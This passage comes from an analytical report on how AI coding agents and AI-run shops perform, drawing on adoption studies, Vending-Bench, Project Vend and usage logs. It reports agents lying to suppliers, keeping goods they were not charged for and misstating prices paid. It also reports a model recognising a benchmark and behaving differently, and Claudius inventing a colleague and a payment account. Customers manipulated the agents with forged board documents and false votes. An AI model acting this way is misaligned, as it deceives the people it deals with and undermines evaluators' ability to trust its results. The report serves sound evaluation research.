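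The single regression is unreliable when effects change over time. The method in the last column avoids that problem by estimating the effect separately for each group of projects that adopted Cursor in the same month. Many of these groups have fewer than 100 projects, and He and colleagues suggest that the method may be too noisy to detect a real effect.

Noise alone doesn't explain the difference between the complexity estimates, because the 95% intervals implied by the published standard errors don't overlap: −23% to +20% in the last column, and +27% to +57% for the main method. Another possible reason is that the main method adjusts for a project's current size, which Cursor may have changed, while the separate estimates adjust only for its size before adoption. Statisticians have not settled which approach is better here. The early surge in lines appears with all three methods, so it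 is much better supported than the lasting rise in complexity.

Lines and commits are also poor measures of speed because both can rise without any gain in productivity. METR fixed the tasks in its trials for this reason. Counting only added lines ignores deletions, so a clean-up that cuts a feature from 1,000 lines to 300 would not count as output. The fading gain in lines and commits therefore doesn't prove that projects went back to delivering features at their old pace.

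Most of the projects were small. The median adopter had three contributors and 51 stars, although a few very popular projects raised the mean to 1,475 stars. Small projects can become inactive quickly, which might look like a fading benefit. He and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only months with at least ten commits, and the pattern was weaker but still present. The results may not apply to companies that require code review and employ software testers.

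Some comparison projects probably used AI as well. Developers can use Cursor without saving a rules file, and tools such as ChatGPT often leave no trace in a project. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) shows how much a single signal can miss. Combining several methods turned up 850,157 commits made with Claude Code, but searching for its bot account alone found only 28,154, or 3.3%. Hidden AI use in the comparison projects would probably make Cursor's effects look smaller than they would against projects that used no AI. In the Cursor study, He and colleagues describe their estimates as the effect of adopting Cursor compared with usual practice, which already included some AI.

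Cursor released its agent mode in November 2024 and made it the default in February 2025, so the data cover both agents and simpler assistance. Results were similar for projects that adopted Cursor before and after those dates, but all the projects used models that are now out of date.

### Newer agents

Members of the same team applied their approach to agents that submit whole pull requests, such as Codex, Claude Code and Devin. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, dated adoption from a project's first agent pull request, which in most cases came in spring or summer 2025. They separated projects with no sign of an earlier AI code editor from those that already used one:

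| Average change after adoption | No earlier AI editor (401 projects) | Earlier AI editor (117 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36.3% | +3.1% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +76.6% | −6.3% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +17.7% | +19.0% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +34.9% | +42.9% |

In projects that hadn't used an AI editor before adopting an agent, lines added were still roughly 50% to 110% above the predicted level up to six months later, so gains don't always fade within two months. But Agarwal and colleagues included only projects with at least ten agent pull requests. This excludes teams that tried an agent once or twice and gave up, which makes the gains look more durable. In projects that had already used an AI editor, complexity was above its predicted level two months before they adopted the agent, so the agent can't have caused all of the increase.

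*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed these data to see whether written instructions for AI tools made a difference. Among projects without an earlier AI editor, complexity rose by 53% where developers had saved no such instructions and by 27% where they had. Teams that write instructions may also be more careful in other ways, and the paper presents the result as a hypothesis. Every adopter in the Cursor study had a rules file by definition, so a rules file evidently doesn't prevent complexity from rising.

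*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) covers tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026. It estimates that those who adopted Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and that the gain lasted throughout the four months. These engineers had had access to Copilot in their editors for years, so the result contradicts the idea that agents add little where developers already use AI. Better tools may explain why the result differs, as may the setting, since employees have less freedom than volunteers to drop a project. Microsoft's logs also recorded who used the agents, which can't be determined from rules files.

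The Microsoft result covers output, not code complexity. All the complexity estimates come from projects that adopted AI tools in 2025 or earlier, so they can't show whether agents from late 2026 have the same effect.

### Why accepted changes can still make a project more complex

Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, report a result that seems to conflict with the Cursor study. They examined 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code in 157 projects between February and April 2025. The projects merged 475 of them (83.8%), compared with 91.0% of an equal number of human pull requests by the same developers in the same projects. Developers made no revisions to 54.9% of the merged Claude Code pull requests and 58.5% of the merged human ones.

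Both results can be true because an acceptance rate doesn't depend on how many changes a project receives. Suppose every merged pull request adds 10 points of complexity. Without an agent, a team opens 10 a month and merges 9, which adds 90 points. With an agent, it opens 20 and merges 17, which adds 170. The acceptance rate falls only from 90% to 85%, but complexity grows nearly twice as fast. Each change may be reasonable when a reviewer looks at it alone.

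A merge also may not involve an independent reviewer. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, sampled 2,019 pull requests by Claude Code users from around June 2026. The users merged 95% of these themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. In METR's review of SWE-bench patches, by contrast, maintainers judged code they had not written and accepted a far smaller share.

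Hua also used difference-in-differences to test whether a stronger model raises pull request acceptance. In June 2026, a US government directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 percentage points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua compared 297 of these users with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 all along. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 points (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Before Fable 5 came out, its future users were already getting 92.7% of their pull requests merged within a week, so a better model could not have raised that share by much.

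### How long agent-written code lasts

Researchers can learn more about quality by following code after the merge. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, tracked 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests until someone changed them or 2025 ended. They compared agent and human code within the same 215 projects using a hazard ratio:

hazard ratio = rate of change among untouched agent lines / rate of change among untouched human lines

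A ratio below 1 means that agent code lasts longer than human code. The overall ratio was 0.83, with an interval of 0.75 to 0.93. It was 0.76 for agents that developers supervise closely, mainly Copilot and Codex. For Devin, which works more independently, it was 0.95, so its code did not clearly differ from human code.

These figures give every pull request equal weight. Rahman and colleagues show why that matters with an invented example, in which one pull request adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later, and 99 others add 10 lines each that nobody changes. The reformatting changes 91% of the lines but affects only 1% of the pull requests. When the researchers gave every line equal weight in the real data, the difference between agent and human code was no longer statistically significant.

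Lines of code can survive for similar lengths of time but be changed for different reasons. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026 and found no clear overall difference in survival between agent and human lines, with a hazard ratio of 1.11 and an interval of 0.85 to 1.45. But agent lines received corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, at a 49% higher rate. Within 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. The extra corrective work on agent code tended to be greater in projects that merged more pull requests without review.

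A revert, which undoes an earlier change, is a clearer sign of failure than an edit, but reverts are rare. Xia and Miller estimate that reverts removed agent lines at a 42% higher rate than human lines, but the interval runs from 43% lower to 254% higher, so the estimate is weak evidence of a difference. Hua found no change in reverts within 30 days when developers had access to Fable 5, but that study compared two models rather than agents with people.

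Such results can depend on the method of counting. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), by the same team, analyses its data in 88 ways. Code from supervised agents almost never appeared to change sooner than human code. For Devin, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed its code changing sooner than human code when the calculation treated every line as independent, but only 3 did when it allowed for lines in the same project changing together. The stricter calculation is more sensible, because one commit that reformats a file is a single decision even if it changes 1,000 lines.

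Rahman and colleagues also found that Xia and Miller's result about corrective changes depended on how one classifies the purpose of a commit. Keyword rules agreed poorly with human judgements (kappa 0.38), while language models agreed better (0.69 to 0.72). Xia and Miller used rules and sent unclear cases to a language model, and their own check of 100 commits gave a kappa of 0.94. The exact figure of 49% is therefore uncertain, but Barnett's finding that agents' merged pull requests more often need later fixes supports the direction of the result.

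Survival data also need to include how long each line was in the codebase. At the end of Xia and Miller's study, 75.8% of agent lines and 65.6% of human lines were still unchanged, but the agent lines were newer on average, so there had been less time for anyone to change them. To make this comparison, a team would need to store the merge date of every merged change, the agent or person that wrote it, and the reviewer. It would also need the date of each later edit and the reason for it, because rewriting a line to add a feature is different from rewriting it to fix a bug.

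## A simulated shop and a real shop run by AI agents

A benchmark can simulate months of business in a few hours, so that a forgotten order or a bad purchase lowers the score later on. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built such a simulation in early 2025 and soon afterwards put an agent in charge of a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Comparing the two gives some idea of how much of a deployment a longer, more realistic benchmark can capture.

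### The first Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) simulates a vending-machine business. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day for the machine. It uses a search engine to look for wholesalers and orders goods by email, and a language model writes the wholesalers' replies. A second agent, standing in for a human helper, stocks the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

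In the simulated shop, a formula determines sales, and no customer asks for a discount. Each product has a normal number of daily sales, a reference price and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales react to price. The program also adjusts sales for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety on offer. If a drink with an elasticity of −1.5 sells 10 cans a day at its reference price of $2, and the agent raises the price by 20% to $2.40, sales fall by about 30%, to 7 cans.

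The score is the agent's net worth at the end, counting unsold stock at its wholesale price. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the nine models, with an average of $2,218 over five runs. One person who played for five hours finished with $844. But Sonnet's results varied widely between runs, which the average doesn't show. It increased its net worth in only three of the five, and in the worst one it sold nothing and ended with $476.

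Many of the failures began with a small mistake about deliveries. The agent knew what day an order would arrive and tried to stock the machine that morning, before the goods were there. Checking the stock again later could have solved the problem, but the agent treated the error message as a crisis. In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed and, when it was still charged the $2 fee, tried to report the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a supplier one second's notice of legal action. In its worst run, o3-mini stopped calling its tools in the correct format and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages.

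Backlund and Petersson tested whether agents broke down because their 30,000-token working memory had filled up. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled, while Haiku stopped 24 days before. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. A short test can't detect this kind of failure, because each step was easy and the agents had often done it correctly before.

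### A simulated year

The second version lasts a simulated year, and the score is the bank balance at the end. Andon Labs says in *Vending-Bench 2* that it added problems it had met while running real machines. Suppliers may overcharge, switch the goods or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds.

GPT-6 Astra led the table in September 2026 with an average of $15,515. That is roughly a quarter of the $63,000 or so that a strong human strategy could earn, according to an Andon Labs estimate cited by Epoch AI, though the estimate doesn't come from a person playing for a year. Small differences in rank also mean little. Claude Opus 5 finished $245 ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, but Andon Labs gives margins of $2,094 and $1,181 for their scores.

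The balance also doesn't show how an agent earned the money. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol came second to Astra with $14,428 and cost $104 per run in model fees, against Astra's $810. It also lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't been charged for. Claude Opus 5.5 cut the prices it had paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its old one had charged the lower amounts. Grok 4.7 refused most customer refunds. Andon Labs found these cases by reading the agents' reasoning and emails. It counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model or the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

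Some models may also behave differently because they recognise the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the Vending-Bench paper during its run, including the elasticities and reference prices. The model suspected that a supplier's closure was a trap and that customer complaints were test questions. It placed small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and came 12th. Its doubts about whether the business was real may partly explain its low rank.

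### The shop in Anthropic's office

Project Vend, the real shop, began in spring 2025 with a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran it for a month, according to The Decoder. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and talked on Slack to its customers, who were Anthropic employees. Part of the setting was still artificial. According to Anthropic, the agent's emails went only to Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shop and played the wholesaler without telling the agent.

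Claudius lost money. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. It sold cans of Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where they were free. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what they cost. The shop's value fell most sharply after Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes, which it then sold at a loss. For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account it had invented.

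Customers soon learned they could bargain. Claudius handed out discount codes and gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when about 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced the end of discount codes, then offered them again within days. An evaluator who ended the test at the announcement would have recorded the problem as solved.

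On March 31, 2025, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. By the next morning it was promising to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. When employees objected, it sent many emails to Anthropic's security team, then explained its behavior as part of an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this or why it stopped.

### Changes in the second phase

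Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published in December, covers the following months, when the business did better. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the original model. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records of customers and suppliers, browse websites, and take payment before ordering. New instructions made it research prices and delivery times before answering a request. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and sites in New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

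Anthropic considers the required procedures among the most useful changes, but the experiment can't isolate their effect. The company changed models, tools and instructions at various times throughout. The customers, who were staff, also grew tired of asking for discounts, so a drop in discounts could reflect a firmer agent, a better tool or fewer requests.

The effect of the agent's new manager is easier to trace. After Anthropic added a second agent, called Seymour Cash, as chief executive, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. Seymour refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, so it refused only about one in nine. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the full price of an item. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable in spite of Seymour, but a report on discounts alone would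 have made the new manager look like a success.

The manager's reports weren't reliable either. In one message, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, which should have been $12,350.80. Sales figures taken from the agents' messages would have brought such errors into an evaluation.

As customers found it harder to talk prices down, they tried other things. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Another employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a certain name for the chief executive. Claudius then announced that a staff member had been elected chief executive. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire a security officer at $10 an hour,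 below California's minimum wage.

Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters run the system in their newsroom. According to Futurism, the agent started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. One reporter had shown it forged board documents suspending the chief executive's authority and all for-profit sales. The agents were improving at ordinary trade but could still lose everything to a customer who faked a change to the rules of the business.

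### Shops and start-ups in 2026

Andon Labs has since opened larger businesses. An agent called Luna manages Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Luna hired two full-time workers, but Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarised a visit by a journalist, who found no customers and rapid losses. Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, also reports losses but adds that the employees were satisfied, which a bank balance doesn't measure.

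One dismissal shows how hard it can be to tell what an agent did by itself. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed someone who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten its own written policy and needed a reminder. According to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026), Luna recommended the dismissal, and people reviewed and carried it out. A record containing only "worker dismissed by agent" would omit both the reminder and the human approval.

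Outsiders have asked for logs that separate Luna's decisions from human ones. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, replies that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and that it asks its board for help when tools break or strategy is uncertain. The post doesn't give the number of those requests, so readers can't tell whether people stepped in once a week or ten times a day.

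The other results are too early to judge. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers the first two weeks of a café in Stockholm, when curiosity alone may have drawn customers. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents invent businesses and try to make a profit from real buyers. By December 5, 2026, eight of these businesses had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142. Many human start-ups also lose money at first, so a later count of the businesses that recover would be more informative than these losses.

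### Real failures and their simulated counterparts

The simulation anticipated some of the real problems. Others entered it only after Andon Labs had met them in practice, and several are missing from its published rules:

| Problem in a real business | Counterpart in Vending-Bench |
|---|---|
| Claudius invented a colleague and then alarmed the security team | Similar breakdowns occurred in the first version, published in February 2025 |
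| Claudius sold goods too cheaply | GPT-4o mini also set its prices too low |
| Luna forgot its own policy | Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote daily notes and never read them again |
| Suppliers failed and customers wanted refunds | Andon Labs added both to the second version |
| Customers bargained, forged documents and claimed false votes | None in the published rules |
| Someone reported theft, and the agent offered illegal wages | None in the published rules |
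| Anthropic replaced models, tools and roles during operation | None, because the setup stays the same for the whole run |

The simulation models only part of the work of handling physical stock. Simulated goods can arrive late, but in Project Vend people also stacked the shelves and delivered the orders, and a human had to approve every purchase. The simulated agent has no such help, so its score can't measure how many hours of human work the business needs. Anthropic says only that its agents needed "a great deal of human support".

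In the real shop, Claudius also gave too much away, which Anthropic attributes to training that made the model eager to please, while several models in the 2026 simulations cheated suppliers and refused refunds. These models are newer and may behave differently for that reason, but the simulation also rewards this conduct. Its instructions make the final balance the only measure of success. The sales factors that Andon Labs lists (price, season, weekday and weather) don't include a reputation for refusing refunds, whereas in an office a disappointed customer can come back the next day and tell colleagues.

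Nobody yet knows whether a model's rank in the simulation predicts its results in a real shop. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made money on average in the first simulation, and its successor lost money in the first real shop, but those are different models in different businesses. Newer models have done better in both settings, which is encouraging, but in the real shop they were introduced along with better tools and new procedures. A fair test would need several models running similar shops at the same time, which neither phase of Project Vend had.

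There are also very few real cases. The September leaderboard of Vending-Bench 2 had 63 models with five runs each, or 315 simulated runs. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven real vending machines, all in the offices of AI companies or closely related businesses. Even with the later shop and café, there are too few real sites to calculate a useful failure rate, and one company built or helped to run all of them.

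### Paid projects scored once

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a benchmark that is realistic in another way: it gives agents freelance projects that someone had paid a professional to do. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at first. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

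This is fast progress on work that people buy, so the tasks are less open to the complaint that benchmarks are artificial. But each project gets one verdict, and the index doesn't cover what happens if a client asks for changes, reuses the design a year later or finds an error after publication. The score of 41.3% also doesn't include the time a client would need to find the good results. If someone delegated 100 such projects to Fable 5.2 and spent half an hour checking each one, about 41 would be good enough, and the checking would take 50 hours, or 1.2 hours per usable project.

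Models can also rank differently on different realistic benchmarks. Fable 5.2 scored almost twice as high as GPT-6 Astra on the Remote Labor Index, but Astra led Vending-Bench 2 in September and Fable 5.2 came 12th in November. A company choosing between them would need to know which test resembles its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) took the most direct approach and tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. This is compatible with a score of 41.3%, since employers usually expect acceptable work on far more than four tasks in ten.

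### The case for longer benchmarks

One could make a good case for relying on simulations from this history. Vending-Bench exposed agents' dramatic breakdowns before Claudius had its identity crisis, and at no risk to customers. Its second version incorporated lessons from real machines within months. Designers could add customers who bargain and forge documents, just as they added dishonest suppliers. Newer simulations are more varied. *AutoVend* (2026) lists tests with supermarkets, online shops and shared warehouses. Some of these tests trace profits and losses to particular actions, because final results show little about why an agent succeeded. Running the same simulated year five times can also separate skill from luck, which isn't possible with one real shop.

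This argument is largely convincing on whether an agent can keep a simple business going. An agent that loses track of its deliveries in a simulation shouldn't manage a warehouse. Repeated simulations are also the better way to find rare lies, because the designers know the true prices and can read every email.

The case for simulation is weaker for predicting what will happen in a particular organisation. Designers can add the problems they know about, but the onion contract and the disputed election came from people looking for something nobody had prepared for. Customers then changed their methods as the agent improved. A simulated customer might learn to do the same, but someone would still have to compare its behaviour with that of real customers. Anthropic writes that simulations "only get you so far" and gives the variety of unexpected situations as one reason for running a real shop.

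A simulated year is still one episode, so the next run starts with $500, an empty machine and no unhappy customers from the year before. A longer episode adds memory and delayed consequences, but it leaves out the people who approve purchases, rescue the agent and rewrite its instructions.

Andon Labs could test how much this matters by randomly assigning different models to similar vending machines, keeping the tools and instructions unchanged for several months, and comparing the real ranking with the simulated one. Three models would not be enough, because they can finish in only six possible orders and the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. With five models, that would happen one time in 120. Each model would need several machines, because a weak model could do well in a busy office, and the study would have to count the hours people spent helping each model.

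## What usage and adoption records show

Andon Labs has run only a handful of real shops, while the companies that sell coding agents have records of millions of working sessions, the largest deployment records that exist. These records cover how long agents work, how closely people supervise them and what people ask for, but they contain much less about what happened to the work afterward.

### Turn length and supervision in Claude Code

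Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on data from Claude Code, Anthropic's own product, where the company can follow a session from start to finish. It also uses a sample of traffic from Anthropic's public API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude.

Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Turns in which the agent works alone for 45 minutes are therefore a very small share of Claude Code use.

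The longest turns grew smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic suggests that users came to trust the agent more and gave it more ambitious work, and concludes that models could handle more independence than people allow them. In support, it cites METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. But as Anthropic says, time horizon and turn length aren't directly comparable, because a time horizon measures how long a task takes a person. An agent might do the same task in 20 minutes.

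A long turn may also contain little work. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* links Claude Code records from the firm's customers to their activity on GitHub. In a small sample, one agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automatic checks to finish, and another resumed every ten minutes to check something and produced nothing. The longest 0.1% of turns averaged 0.404 commits each, about 20 times the average for the shortest 90%. Jellyfish calls long-running agents more productive, but an agent that runs for over an hour has far more time to make a commit than one that runs for a minute.

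Anthropic also measured how users supervise Claude Code. By default, it asks the user to approve each action, but users can choose to have every action approved automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

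Experienced users trust the agent more but also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's explanation is that they supervise it differently. Someone who approves every step can refuse a bad command, and so rarely needs to interrupt. With automatic approval, interrupting is the main way to step in. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 10 of every 100 turns. A new user refuses five of the bad actions and interrupts the other five. An experienced user with automatic approval interrupts nine and misses one. The experienced user interrupts more often, in 9% of turns rather than 5%, but catches one fewer mistake.

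The two published rates could therefore reflect better or worse supervision. Telling which would require counts of the actions users refused and the bad actions nobody stopped. People also sometimes interrupt an agent when nothing has gone wrong. In Anthropic's sample, they had enough help to go on alone in 7% of cases, while they gave missing context or a correction in 32% and complained of a slow, stuck or excessive agent in 17%.

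The comparison also doesn't establish that individual users changed. It covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to approve actions automatically from the start. They may also take on harder tasks, which would need more interruptions regardless of the user's habits. Following the same accounts from their tenth session to their 750th would rule out the first explanation.

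### Changes in the mix of users

The longest turns in Claude Code became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic thinks the newcomers may have changed the distribution of turn lengths. People had also come back from holiday, perhaps with fewer hobby projects and more tightly defined work. The shorter turns therefore don't necessarily mean that users had become more cautious.

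New users alone can lower the 99.9th percentile of turn length. Suppose users complete a million turns a week, and 1,000 of those turns last over 45 minutes. The 99.9th percentile is then 45 minutes. If new users add another million turns, all shorter than 45 minutes, the 1,000 long turns make up only one in 2,000, and the 99.9th percentile falls below 45 minutes even though existing users work exactly as before.

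Averages can move in the same way. Here are invented rates of automatic approval, assuming that everyone has the same number of sessions:

| | 1,000 existing users | 1,000 new users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 40% | not yet using it | 40% |
| February, if nobody changes | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| February, if existing users grow more trusting | 50% | 20% | 35% |

In the last row, existing users approve more automatically than before, but the average falls. A company that watched only the average would conclude that its staff were losing confidence in the agent.

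The same difficulty arises in interpreting changes in the kinds of work people do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the combined share for data analysis and writing grew from about 10% to 20%. The agent may have left fewer bugs to fix, or new users may have brought more analysis and writing tasks. The sessions came from about 235,000 people, fewer than two each on average, so comparisons between months are mostly between different people.

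### Growth and parallel agents in Codex

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied OpenAI's Codex, which people increasingly use for documents and data as well as code. Its weekly users increased more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026. The researchers compared personal accounts, business accounts and OpenAI's own staff in June:

| | Personal accounts | Business accounts | OpenAI staff |
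|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Codex and ChatGPT users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Nearly all |
| Codex's share of output tokens from both products | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

The first two rows differ so much because the few people who use Codex use it heavily. The choice of average matters even within one occupation. Among engineers with business accounts, Codex's share of each person's tokens averaged 26.8%, but Codex produced 88.3% of all the tokens these engineers generated. If nine engineers each generate 1,000 tokens, all in ChatGPT, and a tenth generates 91,000, all in Codex, the average Codex share is 10%, while Codex's share of the total is 91%. A manager needs the per-person average to judge how many people have changed their work, and the share of the total to budget for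 tokens.

At some point in the week, 28.6% of OpenAI's Codex users had five or more agents running in parallel, meaning in separate conversations that overlapped for at least 30 seconds. This figure is based on each person's peak, so a single 30-second overlap is enough to count. Total running time is more informative. On June 11, the median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the recent daily total was about 71 hours, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. These totals include gaps of up to 30 minutes, as does Alzahrani's estimate of active time in the 115-day study, so some of the hours may have been spent waiting.

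Johnston and colleagues use OpenAI's staff to show what agent use may look like with few barriers, and they acknowledge that the company is not typical. Its employees have no usage limits and attended training sessions during a company-wide push to adopt Codex. Agent use may develop differently at firms that pay for every token.

### Estimates of how long the work would take

The most widely reported result of the Codex study is that a growing share of users hand over long tasks. In December 2025, 2.1% of personal users sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. For requests of at least an hour, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

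The task times are estimates by a small model, GPT-5 mini, and nobody timed the tasks themselves. The researchers gave the model requests from a random 0.1% sample of personal accounts whose owners allowed OpenAI to train on their data. They told it to estimate how many minutes of hands-on work an experienced human would need without AI, excluding waiting, approvals and the agent's own running time.

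To check the method, the researchers had the model estimate times for 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. The estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers. This is reasonable evidence that the model can tell easy puzzles from hard ones, but weak evidence about an eight-hour threshold, because a model can rank tasks well and still overestimate all of them by 50%. Contest problems are also short and completely specified, unlike a request to build an application.

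The measure has a further weakness, because it counts users with at least one long request. People who send more requests have more chances to send a long one. If each request has a probability p of being that long, the share of users with at least one among n requests is:

share = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 0.1% of requests are over eight hours, a user who sends 21 requests a month has a 2.1% chance of sending at least one that long. Sending five times as many requests would raise the chance to about 10%, and reaching 25.6% would take 296 requests, about 14 times as many. More frequent use could explain part of the rise, though probably not all of it. Measuring the share of requests over eight hours would distinguish the effect of more frequent use from that of a higher proportion of long requests.

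The estimates also describe only what people asked for. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reported that 70.2% of users had made a request estimated to save more than an hour of human work. The model had estimated only how long the work would take a person. A request would still count if the agent failed or the user spent two hours correcting the result.

Epoch AI avoided part of this problem in its study of Codex's own source code by counting only changes that the project had merged. It collected 7,524 merged changes from April 2025 to June 2026 and focused on the 41 main contributors. Three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, read each change's description and a sample of its code, then estimated how many hours an engineer without AI would need to reproduce it. Epoch AI took the middle estimate for each change and added up each contributor's hours by day.

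In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of working days contained more than 24 hours of estimated effort, which no engineer could do by hand. Epoch AI compares this with 2.0% a year earlier, but that figure comes from only two of 101 days. The last quarter of 2025 is a more reliable baseline because it covers 578 days. Its share was 1.0%, which makes the rise look larger.

The three models ranked the changes almost identically but gave different estimates of their size. For a typical change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest, so one model might estimate 24 hours of work in a day where another estimated ten. Epoch AI also had to infer working days from the dates of commits. An engineer who planned a feature for three days and committed it on the fourth would appear to have done everything in one day. Like METR with its transcript estimates, Epoch AI treats the totals as an upper bound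 on the time saved. Its method has a large advantage over OpenAI's because the code is public, so anyone can repeat the estimates with other models or ask an engineer to check them.

### What privacy filters remove

Outsiders can't repeat the studies of private sessions, and even the companies' own researchers see little of the underlying text. To use Anthropic's tool for this work, first called Clio and now Anthropic Insights, a researcher writes a question, such as what type of guidance a person is asking for. Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample, and the tool groups the answers into categories. The researcher sees only the categories and the percentage of conversations in each. OpenAI's researchers likewise used automatic classifiers and did not read users' messages.

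Preventing anyone from reading the conversations protects people who may have pasted in medical records or company secrets, but it makes mistakes hard to find. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that a badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong categories without anyone noticing. Outside researchers in a pilot project first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when Claude applied them to real traffic.

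The filters also remove rare events, even serious ones. Anthropic's February study left out any group of actions with too few cases or too few customers. If an agent deleted three companies' backups, those cases might not appear in the results.

### Outcomes missing from the sellers' records

The biggest gap in these records is what happens to the work after the session. In its June study, Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved the goal and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as a passing test or a commit. By this standard, 15% of sessions by apparent novices succeeded, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge of the task. But maintainers in METR's study rejected many patches that had passed their tests, and a developer can delete a commit after the session. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't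 see whether anyone used the code.

Like other usage logs, these records also lack the counterfactual that METR sought through random assignment.

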